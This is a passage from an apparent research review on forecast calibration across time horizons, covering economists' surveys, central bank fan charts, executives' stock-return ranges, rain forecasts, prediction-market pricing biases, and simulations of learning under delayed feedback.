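The economists were overconfident about growth more than a year ahead and underconfident close to the date. In the last quarter of the year, a 95% range for growth needed only about half a percentage point either side of the forecast, but theirs extended about a full point.

The two checks disagree on long-range inflation forecasts. The economists' ranges look wide enough, but inflation fell outside them too often. This is partly because the forecasts were biased. Seven quarters ahead, the average forecast was almost half a percentage point too high over the whole period. Correcting for each economist's average error raises the hit rate at eight quarters from 71% to 78%. Individual economists' forecasts also had larger errors than the group's average forecast, and some economists probably gave much narrower ranges than the average.

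Simple arithmetic may explain the underconfidence near the date. A year's growth compares average output in that year with average output the year before, so it depends on seven quarterly growth rates. Their weights are ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼, with the largest on the first quarter of that year. If the quarterly rates are unrelated, the variance of the forecast error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights of the quarters still to come. That sum is 2.75 when all seven are unknown and 0.0625 when only the last is. The typical error should therefore shrink to √(0.0625/2.75), or 15% of its original size.

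Actual errors shrank to 18% of their original size for growth and 25% for inflation, but stated uncertainty shrank only to 46% and 57%. Clements suggests that forecasters don't realise how much the published quarters have already determined the year's result. The survey form may also contribute, because economists assign probabilities to bands and can't easily express more precision than a band's width.

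Economists' stated uncertainty about inflation was 2.5 times too large even in last-quarter forecasts, whose results they learn within months, so late feedback can't explain these wide ranges.

The pattern also appears among individual economists. Clements tested them separately and found significant underconfidence in 62% of the tests on inflation within the year and significant overconfidence in 41% of the tests on the next year's growth. The more confident economists were not more accurate. Among the 23 economists with enough forecasts to compare, those who gave narrower ranges for inflation eight quarters ahead tended to make larger errors (the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was −0.46). Adjusting for who had taken part in difficult years weakened the correlation to −0.28.

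### Central banks' fan charts

Several central banks publish inflation forecasts as fan charts, whose shaded bands show how far inflation might stray from the central forecast and widen at longer horizons. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2018), in *Assessing the uncertainty in central banks' inflation outlooks*, checked the charts of four banks. The table gives the average ratio of squared error to stated variance, so numbers above 1 indicate overconfidence. The last column gives the ratio at the longest horizon studied for each bank, with the number of quarters in brackets.

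| Central bank | Period | Forecasts | Same quarter | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1998–2016 | up to 76 | 0.43 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.86 | 1.64 (8) |
| Brazil | 1999–2016 | up to 69 | 1.90 | 0.73 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 2.22 (5) |
| Hungary | 2002–2011 | 34 | 1.05 | 2.49 | 3.95 | 3.24 | 2.85 (6) |
| Sweden | 1999–2006 | 27 | 0.42 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 1.07 | 1.26 (7) |

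The banks' ranges were too narrow at almost every horizon of two quarters or more, similar to the US economists' pattern. But the overconfidence peaked at five quarters in England and at two in Hungary, rather than continuing to grow at longer horizons. Only the two ratios below 0.5 differ significantly from 1, so the statistical evidence is stronger for underconfidence about the current quarter than for overconfidence about later ones.

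A few dates also strongly affect these averages. When Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld compared the average squared error with the average stated variance, every bank except Hungary's was close to calibrated. In the Brazilian data, a few large errors came when the stated ranges were narrow, which pushed up the average ratio.

The Bank of England's ranges also showed some discrimination, in that its errors at horizons of two quarters or more tended to be larger when it had published wider ranges. The other three banks showed little sign of this. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld conclude that central banks can detect lasting changes in uncertainty, sometimes late, but not brief ones. Brazil's central bank, for example, narrowed its ranges sharply in 2007, many quarters after its errors had shrunk. Such a lag is what we would expect to see if a bank were learning from late feedback.

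### Finance chiefs at one and ten years

The narrowest ranges came from company executives. Each quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, for 80% ranges for the return on the S&P 500 share index (*Managerial Miscalibration*, 2013). They collected more than 13,000 ranges for the following year and about as many for the average annual return over the following ten years.

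The one-year ranges contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The hit rate was 59% in the calm period between June 2003 and November 2006. It was 51% in quarters when option prices implied below-average volatility and 23% in the others. The executives widened their ranges when markets were volatile, but not enough.

The surveys drew more than 300 answers each on average, but all the answers in a survey were judged against the same outcome. There were therefore only 40 outcomes, and these overlapped because each covered a full year and a new one began every quarter. Allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the hit rate at 7.8 percentage points, so the hit rate is still far below 80%. A study of Japanese chief executives also found a hit rate of about 36% for 2000 to 2011, but it is only partly an independent test because share prices in both countries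 fell in the 2008 crisis.

Ben-David and colleagues compared the width of the ranges in the ten-year forecasts with the spread of past returns. They could not check the forecasts against outcomes because none of the ten-year periods had ended.

| Return | Average width of executives' 80% range | Width of middle 80% of returns, 1950–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Over one year | 14.5 points | 42.2 points |
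| Annual average over ten years | 9.4 points | 12.4 points |

By this measure the executives were less overconfident about the next ten years than about the next one. Good and bad years partly cancel in a ten-year average. If yearly returns are independent, the average should vary only 1/√10 (32%) as much as a single year's return. The executives' one-year ranges of 14.5 points therefore imply ten-year ranges of about 4.6 points, but the ten-year ranges they gave were twice that wide.

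The executives may have been allowing for doubt about the long-run average return. Ben-David and colleagues found that ten-year ranges were relatively wider when executives disagreed more about long-run returns, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, many people may simply give a range of around ten points to any question about share returns, which is far too narrow for one year but nearly right for a ten-year average. The historical benchmark for ten-year returns is also weak, because 1950 to 2011 contains only six separate decades.

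The executives remained overconfident even after they could check their earlier forecasts. Ben-David and colleagues found 1,185 pairs of forecasts made by the same person at least a year apart, so the actual return for the first forecast was known by the time of the second. When the first forecast implied less volatility than option prices did, the second also implied less 98% of the time.

### Narrow ranges or rare shocks

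The overconfidence at long range may occur because forecasters do not widen their ranges enough as the horizon lengthens. Alternatively, their ranges may be reasonable but look too narrow because the record is short and includes a rare shock that affected all the forecasts at once.

A single shock can sharply raise a forecaster's average ratio of squared errors to stated variances. Suppose this ratio averages exactly 1 over 28 years. If the next year's error is four times the stated standard deviation, that year's ratio is 16 and the average rises to about 1.5. A thousand forecasters with similar forecasts would all show a similar jump because they face the same shock, so they provide far fewer than a thousand independent tests of calibration.

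Much of the gap between stated and actual uncertainty in the US growth forecasts came from the 2008 financial crisis. When Clements repeated the analysis without the surveys from 2007 onwards, the typical error eight quarters ahead fell from 1.60 points to 1.21, while stated uncertainty barely changed, at 1.03. Across the horizons of more than a year, leaving out the crisis removed roughly 40% to 70% of the gap. With only about 24 years of data left, chance alone can easily shift an estimate of typical error by 14%, or 0.17 points at eight quarters, so the remaining gap of 0.18 could be luck.

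Clements concludes that the crisis did not unduly influence the results. That is true of the underconfidence in short-range forecasts, which hardly changes when the crisis is excluded, and of how uncertainty grows with the forecast horizon. Even without the crisis, actual errors in growth forecasts were four times larger at eight quarters than at one, while stated uncertainty only doubled. But the evidence that long-range growth forecasts were overconfident depends much more on the crisis.

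The Bank of England's record supports the same reading. Several studies published between 2004 and 2007 found its ranges too wide. With data up to 2016, Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld found most of the ranges too narrow. They also tested a mechanical rule that set the width of each range from the Bank's errors over the previous five years. On the same forecasts, the rule's ratio was 1.71 at four quarters and 2.56 at eight, against 2.11 and 2.27 for the Bank's own ranges. A formula has no psychological bias, so a similar shortfall in its ranges suggests that errors grew in a way that was hard to predict from the recent past.

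Rare shocks don't fully excuse the forecasters. A calibrated range has to allow for the chance of a crisis, so it should look slightly too wide in calm years and much too narrow in a crisis. Only a record with a representative number of crises can show whether the width was right. But the finance chiefs' ranges were too narrow even in calm years, when they contained the outcome 59% of the time. 58% of their one-year ranges implied less volatility than the S&P 500 had shown in its calmest year in six decades. These results show overconfidence at a one-year horizon, but they don't show that calibration gets worse at longer horizons.

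The Good Judgment Project's steady calibration doesn't settle the matter either, because few of its questions stayed open as long as the horizons at which economists became overconfident.

All these records end before the inflation of 2021 to 2023. That period would be a valuable test, but prices rose quickly in many countries at once, so it would count more as one shared shock than as many separate outcomes. According to the Banque de France (2026), at the end of 2025 euro-area forecasters were still stating high uncertainty about growth and inflation a year ahead, although they disagreed little about the most likely outcome. Whether their ranges are now too wide can be judged only once the outcomes are known.

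Changes in how central banks communicate could make the calibration of their forecasts harder to check. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026) reports that central banks increasingly add scenarios to fan charts. Bauer, Berge and colleagues (2025), in a background paper for the Federal Reserve, found that major central banks convey uncertainty mainly in words. Researchers can't score a scenario or a phrase such as "elevated uncertainty" for calibration unless the bank attaches a probability to it.

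### Rain forecasts up to nine days ahead

Weather forecasters see far more outcomes than economists do. Murphy and Winkler provided an early benchmark by measuring the skill of US rain forecasts, which is the percentage by which they improve on the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. In their 1992 study, next-day forecasts had a skill of 38% in the cooler half of the year and 24% in the warmer half.

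Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, examined rain forecasts over a longer range. They collected 169,163 probabilities from the broadcaster's website over 14 months, covering 42 US locations and lead times from the same day to nine days ahead. The broadcaster's next-day skill was similar to the earlier forecasters' in the cool season, at 39%, and lower in the warm season, at 19%.

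The table covers the whole year. The spread is the standard deviation of the stated probabilities. The slope is calculated from Bickel and Kim's published figures using the same kind of straight-line fit as for the nuclear and border forecasts, so a value below 1 indicates overconfidence.

| Days ahead | Skill | Spread of forecasts (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 23 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 23 | 1.0 |
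| 3 | 16% | 14 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 8% | 12 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5% | 12 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0% | 14 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −12% | 22 | 0.3 |
| 9 | −8% | 19 | 0.3 |

As lead time increased to five days, the forecasts' skill fell steeply, but their probabilities moved closer to the base rate of about 21%, and the slope stayed near 1. Beyond six days, the probabilities spread out again, although they contained almost no information. At eight and nine days, always stating the base rate would have scored better than the forecasts did.

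The change coincided with a shift in how The Weather Channel produced its forecasts. Its meteorologists rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead, so the public saw the computer models' output directly. Oddly, 24% of the eight-day forecasts gave a 60% chance of rain, while fewer than 1% gave 50%. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time at every stated probability, so calibrated forecasts would have had to stay within that range.

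The limits of weather science explain the loss of skill, but Bickel and Kim point out that these limits do not explain the loss of calibration. The company could have corrected most of the long-range error without better meteorology by moving the models' probabilities towards the base rate.

Human editing caused a different error at short range. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain on the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Its meteorologists edited the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then adjusted the probabilities to fit. Bickel and Kim suspect that the software treated probabilities below 29%, the cutoff for a dry forecast, as nearly equivalent. This error can occur even when the slope is 1.0, because the slope describes the average relationship across all the probabilities.

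The long-range problem remained several years later. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, analysed almost 13 million forecasts from three providers, issued between November 2008 and October 2010. When The Weather Channel forecast a 60% chance of rain in the US Northeast six days ahead, it rained 65% of the time, compared with 46% at seven days and 35% at nine. When it forecast a 0% chance, it rained 12% of the time at six days and 19% at nine.

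The error recurred in two separate periods and began at about the same lead time in both, so a shared shock can't easily explain it. A shortage of feedback can't easily explain it either, because the published probabilities remained badly calibrated after years of daily results.

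## Prediction market prices far from settlement

A trader who could have bet against The Weather Channel's nine-day rain forecasts would have made money. Prediction markets let people make such bets on elections, sports and many other subjects by trading contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens. Someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening expects to profit, on average, by buying the contract for 70 cents. Such purchases push the price up, and sales by traders who think the event is less likely push it down, so journalists and researchers commonly read a price of 74 cents as a 74% chance.

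Each contract has a Yes side and a No side. A Yes and a No together always pay exactly a dollar, so their prices add up to about a dollar. A trader who thinks Yes is too expensive at 74 cents can buy No for about 26 cents.

Betting prices often show favourite-longshot bias, despite the incentive to correct it. Researchers have studied this bias at racetracks since the 1940s. Longshots (bets on unlikely outcomes) cost more than their chances justify, and favourites cost less. Suppose contracts at 10 cents win 6% of the time and contracts at 90 cents win 94% of the time. Both prices are too close to 50%, so they are underconfident, with a recalibration slope of about 1.25. On average, longshot buyers lose 40% of their stake and favourite buyers earn about 4%.

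Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this pattern in 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based market. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, and purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.8%. The 19% loss is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, because a few events attracted much of the money. When every event counted equally, longshot buyers gained 4%. The bias was clear in crypto and politics markets but not in sports.

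### Intrade prices more than 100 days out

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, ran the first large test of whether the bias depends on the time left. They analysed 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an early prediction market site. Many markets depended on the same event, such as the 2004 US presidential election, so they sorted the markets into 597 groups and drew ten transactions from each.

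Contracts priced at 20 cents won 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents won 87.4%. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. A recalibration line through each pair of points, in log odds, has a slope of about 1.3 for all markets and 1.7 for political markets. Prices were too close to 50 cents, and this bias was stronger more than 100 days before expiry than closer to it, although splitting the data this way made the estimates less precise.

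The error persisted long enough for traders to exploit it with a simple rule. Buying every contract above 50 cents and selling every contract below would have returned 9.6% on average in the later half of the markets. But a trader who valued money a year away 25% less than money today would have gained nothing.

### Slopes by subject and distance

Le had far more data, covering 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, up to the end of 2025. Le fitted the recalibration formula separately for six subjects, nine distances from settlement and four trade sizes, using only prices between 5 and 95 cents. On Kalshi, the average slope *b* rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before settlement. Distant prices were therefore mostly underconfident, while economists and finance executives tend to be overconfident at long range.

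The slopes behind this average differ greatly between subjects. The table gives Kalshi's slopes, and the last column gives Polymarket's longest-range slopes where Le had enough data.

| Subject | Last hour | 12–24 hours | 2–7 days | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month | Polymarket, over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.08 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.34 |
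| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

When *a* is near zero, a price *p* corresponds to a chance of

*p*ᵇ / (*p*ᵇ + (1 − *p*)ᵇ).

A price of 70 cents on a political contract a week before settlement implies odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a chance of about 83%. The chance is about 71% for a sports contract at the same price and distance from settlement. It is about 64% for a 70-cent weather contract in its last hour, because those weather prices are overconfident. These conversions leave out *a*, which averaged close to zero in politics but not in every subject.

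Different contracts trade at different distances from settlement, so a changing mix of contracts could have produced the rising slopes. To check this, Le selected 2,859 contracts that had traded at every distance from under a day to over a month. Among these, the political slope rose from 1.34 in the last day to 1.63 beyond a month, and the sports slope rose from 0.89 to 1.37. Crypto and weather slopes became erratic because few contracts on those subjects stay open that long.

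The results are also less precise than the number of trades implies, because a single election can settle thousands of trades. Allowing for this made the standard errors about 50 times larger. Roughly half of the variation among Le's 216 slopes was estimation noise.

Political prices were underconfident on both platforms, but on Polymarket the calibration slope peaked at 2.08 between two and seven days before settlement and fell to 1.08 beyond a month. More than a month out, a 70-cent political contract had about a 71% chance of paying out on Polymarket and 81% on Kalshi. The evidence that political prices are underconfident is therefore stronger than the evidence that their underconfidence keeps growing with time to settlement.

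### Errors close to settlement

Later data support the reversal in weather markets. *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Two days before the temperature peaked, longshots were about one percentage point too expensive. Six hours before the peak, contracts priced between 75 and 95 cents won about 10 percentage points less often than their prices implied. Overall, prices still became more accurate as the peak approached, because most contracts were cheap and fairly well calibrated.

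Sports prices can be severely underconfident just before a market closes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on US basketball, baseball and ice hockey, and found good calibration from about four hours to half an hour before the close. In the last ten minutes, the calibration slope was 1.6 in basketball, 2.1 in baseball and 4.6 in hockey, where teams priced at 40 cents almost never won. Moshrefi suggests that traders with losing positions overpay for the other side as insurance.

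The way the study measures time may explain some of this. The market closes when the game ends, and nobody knows in advance exactly when that will be. If a losing hockey team equalises late, the game goes to overtime, and trades made before the equaliser may no longer fall in the last ten minutes. The trades left in that window come disproportionately from games in which the losing team never recovered.

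### The price of waiting

Prices far from settlement can be too close to 50% even when traders' beliefs are accurate, because a contract ties up money until it settles. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay at most 1/1.05² dollars, or about 91 cents, for a guaranteed dollar in two years. Suppose everyone knows that an event will not happen. A No contract is worth about 91 cents, and since the Yes and No prices add up to a dollar, Yes can trade near 9 cents, which a reader would take as a 9% chance. By the same calculation, Yes can trade near 5 cents with a year to go and 0.4 cents with a month to go.

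*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. The "No" side traded at around 96 cents for months. Buying it at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but would have locked up the money for most of the year.

Page and Clemen show how the same cost affects less certain events. Suppose Yes trades at 80 cents with two years to go, and traders again want 5% a year. Buying Yes makes sense only to traders who put its chance above 0.80 × 1.05², or 88%, and buying No only to those who put it below 1 − 0.20 × 1.05², or 78%. Everyone in between stays out. This range extends eight points above the price but only two below, so the wait usually deters more buyers of the favourite, Yes, than buyers of No, and the price falls towards 50 cents. At 50 cents the range is symmetrical, so waiting creates no bias.

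The model fails for the most extreme prices. With these numbers, nobody should pay more than 91 cents for either side, but Intrade traders paid more than that on distant events, and prices near 0 and 100 cents were fairly well calibrated. Page and Clemen suggest that some of these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the published price.

### Correcting prices for the delay

A favourite can trade below a dollar because traders doubt the outcome or because they must wait for the money. To isolate the cost of waiting, Gebele and Matthes selected Polymarket markets with almost no doubt left, where one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and had not later reversed sharply. At each distance from settlement, they took the highest prices and treated the gap to a dollar as the cost of waiting. That cost averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined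 the highest prices. They then raised all prices to offset it.

Before the correction, the average gap between payoff and price among contracts at 90 cents or more grew by 1.7 percentage points for every extra 100 days to settlement. The correction lowered this growth to between 0.9 and 0.2 points, a reduction of 48% to 88%. Correcting one set of events with a cost estimated on another reduced the growth by 56% to 93%.

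The upper figures are probably too high. They rely on slightly lower prices, which are more likely to reflect doubt about the outcome, and the method counts that doubt as a cost of waiting. Excluding markets with sharp reversals is also risky, because it removes some favourites that went on to lose. Favourites far from settlement have more time to lose, so the exclusion could have created part of the pattern that the correction then removed.

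The correction also improved calibration much less outside the group of near-certain contracts. In a larger sample that included lower prices, it reduced the squared calibration error by 20% for contracts more than 180 days from settlement, which narrowed the typical gap between price and frequency from about 7.0 points to 6.3. Within 30 days of settlement, it reduced the squared error by only 1%.

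Evidence from market design is mixed. In some Polymarket events with several possible winners, traders can convert a set of No contracts into cash plus Yes contracts on the remaining outcomes, which frees most of their money early. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar in these events, as the waiting explanation predicts. But Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that bettors on longshots lost 26% of the money they spent in these events, compared with 10% elsewhere. They compared different events, which may attract different bettors, so their result doesn't show that freeing the money made prices worse.

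### Paying traders to wait

If tied-up money causes the bias, paying interest on that money should reduce it. Kalshi began paying interest in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025 for selected long-running markets. Too few long contracts had settled by early 2026 to judge the results, so Maresca (2026) simulated the policy in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*

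Each of the 400 simulated markets had ten traders, all run by the language model GPT-5.2. The event being traded had a true chance of either 5% or 95%, and each trader received a private sample of 200 random draws from which to estimate it. After ten rounds of trading, traders could invest their remaining cash at a safe 4% a year or in a riskier asset with an expected return of 10%. Half the markets settled after four days and half after two years. In each group, half the markets paid 4% interest on contracts. The traders' information was equally good for both settlement times, which is almost never true of real events.

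| Final round | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price error | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of that. The 83% is rough, because the 95% interval for the effect of interest runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. Interest had a clearer effect on participation. But the gap between buying and selling prices stayed much wider than in the four-day markets, so trading was still thin by that measure even when the price was nearly right.

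The error from waiting was surprisingly small. An extended version of an earlier theoretical model predicted about 6 points, and Maresca estimates a bias of 4.7 to 10.9 points in Intrade prices more than 100 days before settlement, though the Intrade figures are for prices of 20 and 80 cents and so are not directly comparable. Contracts priced at 80 cents win 87% of the time. Maresca suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in real markets may reflect uncertainty about distant events, but uncertainty alone lowers discrimination, not calibration, so it can't explain this gap.

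### What waiting leaves unexplained

The cost of waiting is far too small to explain political prices close to settlement. At 5% a year, waiting a week lowers a contract's value by less than a tenth of a cent, but the 70-cent political contract is about 13 cents too cheap. Interest doesn't explain the difference between platforms either. Kalshi started paying interest almost a year before Polymarket, yet Le found higher slopes on Kalshi more than a month before settlement in all three subjects that could be compared. The platforms differ in many other ways, and some of Kalshi's trades predate its interest payments.

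Thin trading doesn't fit the evidence well as an explanation for miscalibrated prices. Page and Clemen found no link between trading volume and calibration. On Polymarket, longshot buyers lost 29% in the markets with the most previous trading and 4% in those with the least. Large trades don't reliably correct political prices on Kalshi, where Le found a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts.

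Bettors may also overestimate small chances or enjoy the possibility of a large win. If so, the errors don't come only from a small group of habitual longshot buyers. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined the 10% of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy longshots. In the following month, these accounts made 27% of longshot purchases by value and lost 22% on them, close to the 20% that other accounts lost on theirs.

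### The beliefs behind a price

Disagreement among traders can push prices towards 50 cents even when there is no delay and the average belief is correct. Page and Clemen build on an older model in which traders with equal budgets stake everything on whichever side they think is too cheap. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly between 60% and 100%, and events of this kind happen 80% of the time. The market balances at about 71 cents, where 71% of the traders buy Yes and 29% buy No, so their combined money exactly covers the payout. That price is nine points too low, although the traders' average belief of 80% is correct.

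Some traders in this example are certain that the event will happen, so they are overconfident even though the price is underconfident. Market prices therefore can't show whether individual traders are well calibrated. If beliefs ran only from 70% to 90%, the price would be 75 cents, so wider disagreement creates a larger bias. Le suggests that strong disagreement may explain the underconfidence of political prices. If traders also disagree more about distant events, the bias would grow with the time to settlement, even if borrowing were free.

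Prices that are too extreme are better evidence of what traders believe than prices that are not extreme enough, because waiting for settlement and this kind of disagreement both make prices less extreme. The overpriced favourites in weather markets are therefore better evidence that traders are overconfident than prices in distant political markets are that traders are underconfident. The cause matters less to someone using a price as a forecast, because past results can show how to correct the price if the same pattern continues.

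Separating beliefs from prices requires asking traders for their probabilities as well as recording their trades. Maresca did this in the simulation, where the average gap between the final price and the traders' mean belief rose from 1.6 points in the four-day markets to 2.3 in the two-year markets without interest. By design, the traders' estimates were no less accurate in the longer markets, but the traders were less willing to bet on them.

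## Theory of learning from late outcomes, and credit assignment

Forecasters' records and market prices can reflect several possible causes of miscalibration at once. A modeller can separate these causes with arithmetic and simulation by lengthening one delay and leaving everything else unchanged. Such models point to four obstacles for a judge who learns outcomes late. There may be too few outcomes, the judge may misjudge the delay and link results to the wrong actions, a single result may have to serve as feedback on many steps, and small errors about single steps may compound.

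### How many outcomes reveal a ten-point error

Suppose a forecaster gives every event an 80% chance, but only 70% of them happen in the long run. The observed share of events that happen would reveal the error, but it varies by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*) after *n* settled forecasts. The standard error falls to five percentage points, half the gap between 80% and 70%, when *n* = 0.21 / 0.05² = 84.

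With 84 forecasts, the chance of finding a statistically significant gap at the usual 5% level is only slightly better than half. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 140 forecasts. If the true rate were 75%, it would take 300 forecasts for the standard error to fall to half the gap. These counts assume that every forecast gives a probability of 80%, so a forecaster who uses many different probabilities needs more forecasts, unless the errors follow a simple pattern such as a single recalibration slope.

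A forecaster who has one such question settle each week, at a short horizon, reaches 84 in a little over a year and a half. Another forecaster, who makes 20 forecasts a year about events ten years away, needs about four years to make 84 and another ten for the last one to settle, or about 14 years in total. During those last ten years, the forecaster makes another 200 forecasts with the same uncorrected habit. Forecasting every week would shorten the total to less than 12 years, but it can't fall below ten however many forecasts are made.

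### Outcomes that share a cause

The calculation assumes that each outcome is independent of the others. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then *n* forecasts carry only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.05, 84 forecasts are worth about 16, and the standard error is 11 points, which is larger than the error the forecaster is trying to find. More forecasts barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20 in this case. Any correlation above about 0.012 puts the equivalent of 84 independent forecasts permanently out of reach.

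The result is less severe if only forecasts made in the same year are correlated. Each year's 20 forecasts then provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and the ten-year forecaster needs 18 years instead of 14. But ten-year windows that start a year apart overlap for nine years, so most of the shocks that affect one also affect the next.

In the extreme case, a whole series of forecasts is about a single event. *The Calibration-Leverage Tradeoff in Exactly Solvable Win-Probability Models* (Mishra, 2026) estimates a cricket team's chance of winning before every ball of its run chase, when the team batting second tries to pass a known target. A chase lasts about 120 balls, but one result settles every forecast. Treating the forecasts as independent understates the uncertainty by a factor of about √120, or 11. The test data contained 18,010 balls but only 164 matches.

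### When the learner misjudges the delay

A learner can see many outcomes and still draw the wrong lesson by linking them to the wrong actions. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009), in *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, simulated a manager who faces this problem when dividing a fixed resource among several activities. An earlier conference version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, describes the simulations in detail, and the figures below come from it.

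The manager has 100 units to divide among three activities, for instance process improvement, maintenance and production. The payoff is

*A*₁^(1/2) × *A*₂^(1/3) × *A*₃^(1/6)

where each *A* is the amount given to one activity. This is an easy problem, with a single smooth peak at 50, 33.3 and 16.7 units, where the payoff is 36.4. The manager starts from a random division and has 240 periods to improve it. If a period is a month, that is 20 years.

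The simulations compare four ways of learning:

- Reinforcement gives more resources to activities that received a large share when payoffs were high, and gradually forgets old results.
- Local search tries random divisions close to the current one and moves towards any that beat the recent average.
- The correlation rule increases activities whose recent changes went along with higher payoffs and cuts the others.
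- The regression rule starts with the correct formula and uses all past data to estimate the three exponents.

Without delays, all four rules came close to the best division. In a second set of 3,000 simulations, the first activity affected the payoff only after a random delay of 0 to 16 periods. The manager's belief about the delay was also a random number from 0 to 16, and the rules' settings varied too. The table shows payoffs as percentages of the best possible payoff, and its last column shows the estimated loss for each period by which the manager misjudged the delay.

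| Learning rule | Payoff, no delay | Periods to settle, no delay | Payoff, random delays | Runs that settled, random delays | Loss per period misjudged (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 99.7% | 41 | 84.5% | 94.5% | 2.6 |
| Correlation | 99.8% | 58 | 76.5% | 56.4% | 1.8 |
| Local search | 97.4% | 86 | 62.8% | 80.1% | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement | 93.8% | 52 | 76.6% | 99.4% | 0.7 |

A manager who picks a division at random and never changes it gets 74.5% on average. When the manager believed there was no delay, all four rules eventually did worse than this as the true delay grew. Even the regression rule did worse, although it used the correct formula, because the manager was fitting it to mismatched data.

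A delay does much less harm if the manager knows its length. A manager who knows that the delay is three periods compares today's payoff with the division chosen three periods ago, which produced it, so the data are correct but late. Rahmandad and colleagues found that all four rules reliably reached the best division when the manager judged the delay correctly. The conference version adds that the lesson may be out of date when it arrives, because the manager has since tried other divisions. In the random-delay simulations, each period of true delay lowered the correlation rule's performance by 1.7 points beyond the effect of any misjudgement, but it did not clearly hurt the other rules.

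The payoff formula shows how a wrong belief can sustain itself. Suppose the manager has found the best division and moves five units from the first activity, which works with a delay, to the second, which works at once. The payoff immediately rises from 36.4 to 38.1, because the first activity still benefits from its old allocation. When the cut to the first activity takes effect, the payoff falls to 36.2, slightly below its starting level. A manager who believes that both activities work at once credits the cut with the gain and blames the later loss on whatever division is in place by then.

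In one illustration, a plant manager expects process improvement to pay off after three months, but it takes about a year. Output is still down after three months because workers have spent time on improvement instead of production. The manager concludes that the programme has failed and moves people back to production, which raises output at once. The manager keeps cutting improvement work until machine failures start to reduce output. Eventually every change seems to make things worse, so the manager stops experimenting, convinced that the plant can do no better.

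The simulated managers never state probabilities, so their mistakes are not direct evidence of miscalibration. But a forecaster who misjudges a delay can make a similar error. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance of happening within ten years, and 70% of them do. If the events occur at a constant hazard rate, only about 30% will have happened after three years. A forecaster who expected most of the results by then would compare that 30% with the stated 70% and start to lower forecasts that were already calibrated.

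The simulated managers also never question their belief about the delay. Real managers might question it, but the feedback gives them little reason to if they think they have already found the best division. Experiments with people, including *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations.

### Why longer delays need far more experience

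In the allocation problem, a good division can be repeated indefinitely, but many real strategies require a sequence of actions, such as investing for several years and then selling. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) simulated organisations that choose one of three actions in each period. The payoff depends on the current action and those in the previous *K* periods. The best strategy is to invest for *K* periods, earning nothing, and then collect a payoff of 1 in the next period.

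Because earlier actions affect the current payoff, the organisation has to learn how good each action is after every possible recent history. There are 3 × 3ᴷ combinations of action and history, or 9 with a delay of one period and 2,187 with a delay of six. For each delay, Rahmandad chose the learning settings that would give the organisations their best chance, then ran 1,000 simulations. The last column of the table shows separate runs, in which organisations spent the first 60% of the time choosing evenly among actions they had already tried.

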